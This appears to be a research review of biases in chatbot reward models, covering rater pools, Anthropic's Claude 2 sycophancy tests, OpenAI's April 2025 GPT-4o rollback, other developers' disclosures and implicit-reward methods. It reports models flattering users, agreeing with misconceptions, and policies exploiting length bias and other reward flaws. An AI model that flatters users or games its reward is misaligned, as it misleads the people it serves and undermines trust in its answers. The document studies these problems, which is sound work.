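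All the study's comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, so it can't show that another pool of raters shares the preferences of Chatbot Arena's voters. The check with 50 people doesn't show this either, because they were explaining other people's choices, not making their own. In both studies, a few features explain most choices within a dataset. For someone assessing a private reward model, the 21 categories are a reasonable checklist of what its raters probably noticed. Finding out whether those raters favored or disliked each one, and how strongly, requires other evidence.

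### What is on record about developers' raters

OpenAI's 2020 data included rater codes, but no developer is known to have released anything similar for its current chatbots. Most of what is known about the raters comes from journalists.

The most detailed account of private raters is Cox's (2026) *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media investigation of OpenAI that drew on leaked documents. It describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of answers. Sometimes they also see a summary of the user's earlier requests. According to one guide, an excellent answer should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarizes the investigation, reports that the contractors score answers from one to seven and try to steer ChatGPT toward less sycophancy, fewer emojis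 and more restrained, professional language.

Project Lily's raters judge on behalf of someone else and have been warned about sycophancy. Chatbot Arena's voters had no such warning, so their 23-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims is a poor estimate of what Project Lily's raters would do. Those raters may still favor flattery despite the warning, since a rater who wants an answer to be warm may prefer one that takes the user's side. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trains a reward model on their ratings.

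Project Lily is probably a small part of OpenAI's rating work. A second investigation, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), cites an internal document stating that OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which says it hires experts for their judgment. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how another platform, Outlier, recruited journalists. Experts may be better than crowd workers at spotting a false claim in their own field, which would weaken any preference for responses that agree with it.

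Google also relies on contractors. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that thousands of people rate and moderate the output of Gemini and other Google products through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. The article, reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, also names Accenture as a contractor and Appen as a former one. One rater said they had ten minutes for each task. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on the same reporting, reports that US raters earn $16 to $21 an hour and that their guidelines change rapidly. If the guidelines change often, Google's preference data may not reflect any single set of instructions. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that some of GlobalLogic's earlier recruits were academics in the humanities.

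Less is known about Meta and Anthropic. Smith (2025) reports in Fortune that Meta hires people through Alignerr and Outlier to review real conversations with its chatbots. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. Futurism describes safety guidelines that the magazine Inc. obtained from Surge AI, whose contractors help to train models such as Claude. The guidelines cover medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence. Surge AI last updated them in July 2024, so Claude's current raters may follow different rules.

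Other guidelines became public by accident. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, which owns Outlier, kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open. The files included at least seven instruction manuals for Google, some of which addressed weaknesses in Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Meta's files set standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. Such files show what worried a developer at the time, but not how raters applied the instructions.

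### How the missing facts could change a bias

The mix of prompts alone can decide the direction of a bias. Suppose a developer's raters show the same gaps as Community Alignment's, +4.1 points for valid factual claims and −2.3 for invalid moral ones, and the developer's dataset contains only these two kinds of claim. The overall gap is positive if valid factual claims make up more than 36% of the data and negative if they make up less. Developers that collect comparisons on real conversations know their own mix of prompts, but outsiders don't.

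Agreement rates would show how much of a pool's data is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who saw the same pair of answers again preferred the same one 68% of the time. If each rater has a settled favorite and picks it with probability p each time, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. So about one choice in five goes against the rater's own usual preference. Random errors at this rate shrink every gap to 60% of its true size, because each one moves a comparison from one side to the other. A real preference of 20 points would appear in the data as 12. The 68% comes from only 75 repeated comparisons, and other pools may be steadier.

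Hired raters may well be more consistent than most. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that companies can monitor the people they hire, while casual users may vote without paying attention. If a developer's raters share the tastes of Chatbot Arena's voters but choose more carefully, the private data will show the same biases more strongly. Filtering can also change which biases remain in the data. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences 74% of the time and their slight ones 59%, so the researchers kept only the strong ones for testing models. A developer that filters its training data this way would lose biases that mostly affect close choices.

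Tired or hurried raters may all err in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible hypothesis to test, that when working conditions shift many raters' judgments alike, the shift can pass into the reward model even if the raters work independently. More data would not average it out. For example, raters with ten minutes per task might favor answers that look well organized over answers that take time to check. People outside the company cannot tell whether this happened without records of the time spent on each comparison.

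Some raters don't make the judgments themselves. One contractor Cox interviewed admitted to using AI while helping to train OpenAI's models, and another said that people lose their jobs for it "all the time". Mercor bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. When raters use AI undetected, a developer's supposedly human data contains a chatbot's preferences, including the preference for long and vague answers that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured in AI judges. A third contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. A few such raters among thousands would hardly matter, but a developer would need to measure how many there are, and none is known to have published a figure.

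## Checking the catalogs against developers' own disclosures

Developers sometimes publish tests of their own reward models or explain how their rewards went wrong. These disclosures are few, and some concern models long out of use, but they provide direct evidence of what a production reward favored, which studies of open models and public data can't provide.

### The reward model behind Claude 2

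*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest test of a production reward model, and one of the earliest. It studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, a chatbot it has since retired. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so they had access to the model. Anthropic had trained it on human judgments of helpfulness and an AI model's judgments of harmlessness.

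The researchers first looked at the human judgments. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which was also part of the reward model's training data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The team then predicted the raters' choices with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters liked the feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score built from named features. It predicted 71.3% of choices in new data correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset (roughly 72%).

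Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' choices, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted them better. The effects were small, and no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raising that chance from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score only 0.24 higher. Raters also favored truthful answers. The agreement feature didn't record whether the user was right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF was appropriate.

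For the main experiment, the team collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads, and GPT-4 suggested the rest. In each test a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The reward model scored three kinds of answer:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- an explained correction, which gives reasons in a paragraph
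- a sycophantic answer, which argues persuasively that the user is right

The reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic answer, but at the hardest of the researchers' eight difficulty levels, it preferred the sycophantic answer for 15 of the 33 misconceptions. That is 45%, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

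These two figures, often cited as measurements of sycophancy, probably overstate it. The 95% comes from comparing a full-paragraph sycophantic answer with a one-sentence correction, and a reward model that rewarded detail rather than sycophancy would give the same result. The sycophantic answers also had an advantage because the team generated 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that a related Anthropic reward model scored highest, but did not select the corrections this way.

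The 45% may also partly reflect mistakes the reward model shared with the user, rather than a tendency to favor the user's view. The team measured each misconception's difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to its being true, so the hardest ones are those that Anthropic's own model rated most plausible. A few of the misconceptions are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The researchers called the dataset a proof of concept and recommended a larger one with more thorough fact-checking.

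Even so, a reward model used to train a leading chatbot sometimes scored a well-written falsehood above a well-explained correction. Shapira and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in three small open models, which scored correction higher on most prompts and agreement higher on a large minority. The percentages aren't comparable, because their study compared average scores over many answers.

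Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers, five for each misconception, whether the explained correction or the sycophantic answer was better. The workers, who could not look anything up, tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The team expected the workers' judgments to be more reliable because none of them was the user who held the mistaken belief. OpenAI later added users' own ratings to its reward, and those can come from the person who holds the mistaken belief.

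### Mixed results from optimization

In the simplest case, a reward model that sometimes prefers sycophantic answers should make a chatbot more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Second, they measured sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Third, they repeated that measurement for an older Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters and its own reward model.

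| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning of Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning of the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising a text more if the user likes it | No decrease reported | Rose | Rose |
| Changing an answer to fit the user's guess | Fell | No increase reported | Rose |
| Repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

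The same reward model made the poem mistake less common under best-of-N sampling and more common under reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different starting models and different prompts, and either could explain the difference. Someone who knew only that the reward model favored sycophancy would have wrongly predicted the direction of the change under best-of-N sampling for two of the three forms of sycophancy.

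The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model without retraining it, by adding a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them to the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers than sampling with the ordinary one. The network could therefore distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

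In another test, they told a model to write sycophantic answers and sampled 4,096 for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available. Across all the misconceptions, selecting answers with this reward model still reduced sycophancy on average.

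### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers had probably contributed to this. They also argued that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it away, but the sycophancy persisted. That argument is reasonable, but it only shows that the reward model failed to fix the problem, not that the reward model caused it.

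Evidence about other models conflicted for years. Researchers at Anthropic found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later test on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the result, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out.

The best recent evidence is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which reports three sycophancy tests on three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at each major stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Fine-tuning made all three models more likely to echo a user's opinions and protect a user's self-image, but less likely to abandon a correct answer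 under pressure.

The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training had ended. OLMo 3 agreed with users 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. A study of preference-based reward models would not have found the source of that increase.

This evidence applies only partly to Claude 2 or ChatGPT. The three open models learned directly from preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning against a reward model can change a model's behavior more than these methods can. Fine-tuning on example answers may also pass on the effects of an earlier reward. OpenAI fine-tunes on ideal responses written by people "or existing models", and if those models were sycophantic because of their own rewards, the new model could learn sycophancy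 before its reinforcement learning starts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the company had seen the model flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. On May 2 it published the fullest account any large developer has given of a training reward that went wrong.

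OpenAI was more cautious than many summaries of the episode, which attribute ChatGPT's sycophancy to a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. The table separates what OpenAI stated as fact from what it offered as an explanation.

| Statement in OpenAI's account | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Fact |
| It also included changes to memory and newer data | Fact |
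| Evaluations before launch generally looked good | Fact |
| No evaluation used to approve launches tracked sycophancy | Fact |
| The changes looked beneficial one by one but together tipped the balance | "Early assessment"; each "may have played a part" |
| Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
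| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have tested the explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time. It has not published results from any such test. It also gave no figures for how sycophantic the model was before or after the changes, or for the weights on the signals.

An earlier, shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, without hedging. It also presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the later account said the update introduced an additional reward based on those ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but OpenAI didn't explain the difference.

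Later research supports one of the suspected minor causes, ChatGPT's memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user placed just before the user's message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. ChatGPT's memory supplies similar information, so it could have contributed more than OpenAI had evidence for at the time.

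For the bias catalogs, the most interesting disclosure is OpenAI's statement that its primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what this signal consisted of. If it was mainly a reward model trained on human preferences, then at least one leading developer believed its reward model worked against sycophancy overall, which is the opposite of what is usually reported about open models. This would still fit the more detailed results, since open models also favor correction on most prompts. OpenAI's explanation works like a weighted sum in which a second signal gains enough weight to reverse the total.

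The A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, failed for a related reason. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had added to the reward. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the signal will encourage flattery during training and then make the flattery look like an improvement in the A/B tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched the model because users seemed to like it.

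### Private and open reward models on the same tests

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested an open reward model alongside its own. Meta did in *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on an earlier generation of its language models. Meta had trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and it compared both with two open reward models and with GPT-4, which it prompted to choose the better answer. One of the open models was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, which several of the bias catalogs also tested. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each model agreed with the human raters.

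| Model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | OpenAI summaries | Stanford forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL (open) | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 54.7 | 75.7 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (open) | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
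| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 |

On Meta's own helpfulness data, the DeBERTa model did little better than guessing. The test favored Meta's reward models, which Meta had trained on similar comparisons, but it does show that a reward model used in several bias studies poorly predicted the judgments of one developer's private raters. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, one open model scored above 50% and the other, SteamSHP-XL, scored below it. Someone who had tested only SteamSHP-XL would have expected Meta's models to prefer the more harmful answers.

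Accuracy is weak evidence of whether two models share a bias. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of the helpfulness comparisons and the DeBERTa model on 53.8%. They could have made the same choice on anywhere from 17% to 91% of the comparisons, depending on how their errors overlapped. If their errors were unrelated, they would have made the same choice on about 51%.

Meta also broke its results down by how much better raters judged one answer to be. Its helpfulness model agreed with them on 80.7% of the comparisons where they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% where the difference was negligible. A bias toward some surface feature can most easily decide the outcome in close comparisons, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the model performs on them.

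Public data is more relevant than these accuracies suggest, because developers have trained reward models on it. Meta trained both of its reward models on a mixture of its own 1.4 million comparisons and public datasets, and its safety model used all the harmlessness data from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. Anthropic also trained Claude 2's reward model on HH-RLHF. Studies of HH-RLHF in 2023 were therefore examining data that two large developers had used in production. Outsiders don't know whether either company still uses it.

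The online RewardBench leaderboard offered another comparison because it listed private developers' models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) left these models out of the paper because nobody else could reproduce their scores. A copy of the leaderboard from Klu (2024), a software company, includes a private reward model from Cohere, a Canadian developer.

| Reward model | Weights | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
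|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Open | 92.2 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 92.2 | 93.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Open | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Cohere, May 2024 | Private | 89.5 | 96.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 97.7 |

Cohere's model was within half a point of the open ArmoRM on three of the four parts. It did worse on the fourth, Chat Hard, where it got 29% of the questions wrong. Chat Hard contains trick questions and well-written answers to a slightly different request from the user's. This result fits the catalogs' finding that reward models overvalue polish, but is not strong evidence for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some Chat Hard questions, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

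Similar scores also don't mean that two reward models would train similar chatbots. Frick and colleagues found that among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results in training. In Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which reward model scored highest depended on the benchmark. Alibaba compared its in-house model with three open ones on four tests. Its model came first on two, including one Alibaba had built from Chinese users' preferences, and two of the open models came first on one each.

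NVIDIA's open reward models allow a more direct test of bias. On *RM-Bench* (2024), Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's accuracy fell from 81.0% on easy pairs to 56.1% on hard ones, where style favors the worse answer. This 25-point drop compares with 43 points for FsfairX, a much smaller open model that also appears in the catalogs, and 22 points for one of Ai2's 70-billion-parameter models. A large developer's reward model therefore had the same bias toward style as the other two.

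Before Nemotron 3, NVIDIA had also used an open reward model, Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to train a chat model that it released in 2024. NVIDIA trained the reward model only on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. Researchers who test this reward model are therefore testing one used in production, though its developer is unusually open about its data.

### Length and tone in two production rewards

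Length bias is the most studied bias in open reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reported a strong correlation between length and score for a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found length bias across a wide range of open models, although some preferred shorter answers.

The Chinese developer MiniMax confirmed length bias in its own generative reward models. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that they preferred longer answers to potentially better short ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax tried the usual remedies, such as training the reward model on answers of many lengths and on examples designed to fool it. These often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. The company then monitored length throughout reinforcement learning and recalibrated the reward model whenever the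 policy started to exploit it.

This supports the catalogs' findings on length. It also supports the argument by Lamparth and colleagues that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has worked. A bias study done before training might have found nothing wrong with MiniMax's reward models.

Meta avoided the problem in its experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues made sure that the heart model's scores correlated little with answer length. After training, the chatbot's answers were 1% longer with the smaller weight on hearts and 2% shorter with the larger one.

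The team did not prevent the chatbot from becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, a feature that also distorts FsfairX's scores. The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it could reward an upbeat answer whether or not it was true. But it predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. The problem lay more in using hearts to measure answer quality than in the model's predictions of them.

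### How the catalogs did

The table compares the main findings about open models and public raters with what developers have disclosed.

| Bias | Evidence from open models or public raters | Evidence from developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Favored on a large minority of prompts | Similar pattern in Claude 2's reward model; OpenAI believed its primary signal restrained sycophancy | Confirmed in part |
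| Longer answers | Common, but reversed in some newer models | Present at MiniMax; nearly absent from Meta's heart model | Mixed |
| Appealing style over substance | Large drops in accuracy on RM-Bench | Similar drop for an NVIDIA model | Confirmed |
| Exclamation marks and cheerful tone | Strong in FsfairX | Increased by Meta's heart model | Confirmed for user feedback |
| Dislike of refusals | Strong among Chatbot Arena voters, reversed in HH-RLHF | Present in Meta's heart model | Confirmed for user feedback |
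| Goodbyes and fewer follow-up questions | Not listed | Caused by Meta's heart model | Missed |
| Dislike of hedging | Present in all five models that Fein and colleagues tested | None | Untested |
| Preference for certain values or groups' opinions | Depends on the base model | None | Untested |

The catalogs identified broad kinds of bias fairly well. When developers have published evidence on a bias that the catalogs list, the bias has usually appeared in at least one production reward. The catalogs were less useful for predicting whether a given developer's reward would have that bias, as the conflicting results on length show.

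The catalogs did worst on rewards that the studies behind them had not tested. No catalog listed goodbyes, password guessing (which some of Anthropic's training tasks rewarded), or the habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced in part to its "Nerdy" personality reward.

AI judges remain mostly unchecked, apart from MiniMax's report on length. The closest evidence on agreement comes from Meta, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose rubrics either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. But the team had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions.

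The match on sycophancy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the developer's result came first. Sharma and colleagues published their results on Claude 2 in 2023. When Shapira and colleagues tested open models in 2026, they used similar prompts and some of the same question sets. Researchers chose which biases to look for in open models partly by reading what developers had already disclosed. In a proper test, researchers would first find a bias in open models, and a developer would then check for it in a private one.

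### Which results developers publish

Developers decide what to disclose, so the table can't give a success rate for the catalogs. Suppose, for example, that developers check their private reward models for biases 100 times, and 30 of the checks find one. They publish 20% of the results that show a bias, usually after users have noticed something wrong, and 2% of the results that don't. The public then sees about 6 results that show a bias and 1 or 2 that don't. About 81% of the published results show a bias, compared with 30% of all the checks.

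Selection can also work the other way, because a developer that finds an embarrassing bias and fixes it before launch has little reason to tell anyone. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports this. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little information about the changes. If users had not complained, outsiders would probably never have learned about the thumbs-up reward.

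The biases that become public in this way are the ones users can see. People notice when a chatbot praises a terrible idea or says goodbye in every message. They are less likely to notice when it states uncertain answers too confidently, because they would need to know how confident the answer should be. This may be why no developer has reported a penalty on hedging in its own reward model, even though this penalty is one of the most consistent findings in studies of open reward models. The lack of such reports is therefore very weak evidence that private reward models don't have this bias.

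Research papers are selective in a different way, because companies have more reason to publish a bias when they can also present a solution. MiniMax described its length bias in a section on how it dealt with the problem, and Han and colleagues presented the fact that length had hardly changed as a success of their design. Sharma and colleagues' paper is an exception because it reported a weakness in a production reward model without a complete fix, which makes it more credible than most. But it describes one reward model from 2023, and Anthropic has not published a comparable test of the reward models behind its current chatbots.

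Selective reporting weakens claims that something can happen much less than claims about how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that a production reward model can score a persuasive falsehood above a correction, however the case came to light. Estimating how common this is would require test results that developers committed to publish before seeing them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when it announces ChatGPT updates. That promise covers finished chatbots, not reward models, and lets OpenAI decide which limitations to mention.

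## Inferring the reward from released weights

Outsiders can learn something about a reward even if the developer discloses nothing about it. Anyone with the weights of the chat model and its reference model can measure how much more or less likely training made each answer. If training worked as a standard theory assumes, they can calculate the reward from those changes, except for its scale and an unknown constant for each prompt. Meta and Google have published the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and weights for OLMo 3 are available from each major stage of training. The method doesn't work for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers keep the weights private.

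### From two models to a reward

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that makes the following sum as large as possible for each prompt x:

Σ π(y|x) × [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The reward is r, the reference model is π_ref, and β is the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy in a few steps:

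1. Divide the sum by −β, so that the task becomes making it as small as possible. It is now Σ π log[ π / (π_ref exp(r/β)) ].
2. The values of π_ref exp(r/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*. The sum then equals the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x).
3. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero. It reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself.

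The best policy is therefore

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

and taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The first formula takes a reward and gives the policy that training should produce. The second takes two policies and gives the implicit reward, the reward function that would explain the difference between them. Rafailov and colleagues used the second formula to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

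Christian and colleagues mix two conventions for β. They multiply the reward by β in their formula for the policy, and multiply the log-ratio by β in their formula for the reward. If β is the penalty's weight, it should divide the reward in the first formula and multiply the log-ratio in the second.

For example, let β be 0.1. Training raises the probability of answer A from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers that of answer B from 0.10 to 0.05. With natural logarithms,

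A: 0.1 × log(0.40 / 0.20) = +0.069
B: 0.1 × log(0.05 / 0.10) = −0.069

so A's reward exceeds B's by about 0.14. The minus sign doesn't mean that B's reward was negative, because both figures leave out the term β log Z(x). For answers of realistic length, a researcher runs the text through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, and subtracts one total from the other.

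### Why the scale and the prompts matter

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it exactly. It cancels when we compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not to different prompts. Suppose a developer adds 5 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt. Every exp(r/β) for that prompt grows by the same factor, and so does Z(x), so the policy stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the weights whether an answer to one prompt scored higher than an answer to another.

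This matters little for most bias tests, because they compare answers to the same prompt. But it would prevent someone from finding out whether a reward model scores conversations in Swahili lower than conversations in English.

If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too. The gap of 0.14 between A and B would be 0.014 if β were 0.01, and 1.4 if β were 1. The direction of the preference and the ratios between gaps are the same whatever β is. If training left a log-ratio gap between agreeing and correcting answers that was twice as large for questions about health as for questions about history, the reward for agreeing was also twice as large. In some training runs, β changes. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, started the penalty at 0.1 in their own reinforcement learning and adjusted it during training to keep the policy at a target distance.

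### What implicit rewards have revealed

Lambert and colleagues used implicit rewards to evaluate DPO-trained chat models on RewardBench alongside ordinary reward models. The implicit reward of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B-Chat gave a refusal the higher score for 93% of dangerous requests, but gave a proper answer the higher score for just 41.6% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. A chat model from Hugging Face, built on Gemma, had the opposite problem, scoring the refusal higher for only 25% of the dangerous requests and the proper answer higher for 92.4% of the harmless ones. The researchers found these biases without a separate reward model, which is where someone would otherwise look for them.

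Implicit rewards are weaker judges of quality. On older collections of human comparisons, the implicit rewards of the Tülu 2 and Qwen1.5 chat models agreed with the raters 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while most of the leading reward models agreed 71% to 75% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, reports 55.4% for the implicit reward of a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 68.0% for a Skywork reward model of the same size.

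The training data probably explains some of this gap, because *RM-Bench* found that implicit rewards did better than ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons. The formula may also have recovered the right reward despite the low accuracy, if the policy learned preferences that differ from the benchmark's. Even so, the low accuracy means that researchers shouldn't treat an implicit reward as interchangeable with a developer's reward model.

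### The problem of very unlikely tokens

Christian and colleagues applied the formula to one-word answers by ranking every token by its log-ratio, and ran into a practical problem. Most tokens are absurd answers with tiny probabilities, and a tiny probability can change by a huge factor without anyone noticing. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is its probability under one model and q under the other, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

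MWLR = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

An invented example shows the effect.

| Token | p | q | Log-ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Uncommon answer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.035 |
| Junk | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The plain log-ratio ranks the junk token far above the others, and the weighting removes it. If training had reached the exact optimum, the junk token's log-ratio would reflect a real reward. But a policy almost never produces such a token during training, so the reward model almost never scores it, and the change in its probability is most likely a side effect of other changes.

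In the middle row, the uncommon answer has twice the implicit reward of the common one, relative to the same baseline, but a much lower MWLR. With this weighting, the measure shows which changes a user would notice, but it no longer ranks answers by reward. It could therefore miss a rare answer that the reward strongly favored.

Christian and colleagues tested the measure on a model they had altered in a known way. They fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to answer questions like the one about "the greatest thing ever" with one of ten words associated with authority, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "hierarchy". On nine questions left out of the fine-tuning, the model always answered with one of the ten words.

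They then compared the altered model with the original using eight candidate measures. Four of these, including the MWLR, ranked all ten words in the top ten when the questions had the same chat formatting as in training. Without that formatting, the MWLR tied for best with a measure that weights only by the altered model's probabilities. The team preferred the MWLR because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. Words from nine other moral categories had an average score of zero.

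This is a good check that the measure finds a large, deliberately introduced change, but recovering a production reward is much harder. The team trained the model on 360 examples for 50 passes, using supervised fine-tuning and no reward, and the answers were one token long.

### A reward that nobody used

The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even unrelated ones. Christian and colleagues used it to find the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. For "the greatest thing ever", the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". The lowest was the pair of asterisks that starts bold text, and the second lowest was "Love". This matches the value differences they found between reward models built on the two families.

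But Meta didn't make Llama by training Gemma on a reward for freedom, so the implicit reward here is a formal description of how the two language models differ. It reflects every difference in their pretraining data, fine-tuning and formatting. Gemma's tendency to use bold text affects it more than Gemma's tendency to favor love. The comparison is useful evidence about base models, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about what either company rewarded.

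### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Other researchers have tried to build a working copy of the reward model through a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues made an early attempt with language models in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a known reward. They then froze each network and trained one new layer on top to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a set margin.

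The recovered reward models told toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% and 88.52% accuracy, slightly better than the original reward did. Models that outperform the original can't be faithful copies of it, although the team presents this result as a success. The sentences came from a labeled toxicity dataset, with the non-toxic ones used in place of perfect demonstrations, so the result may show mainly that toxicity is easy to learn.

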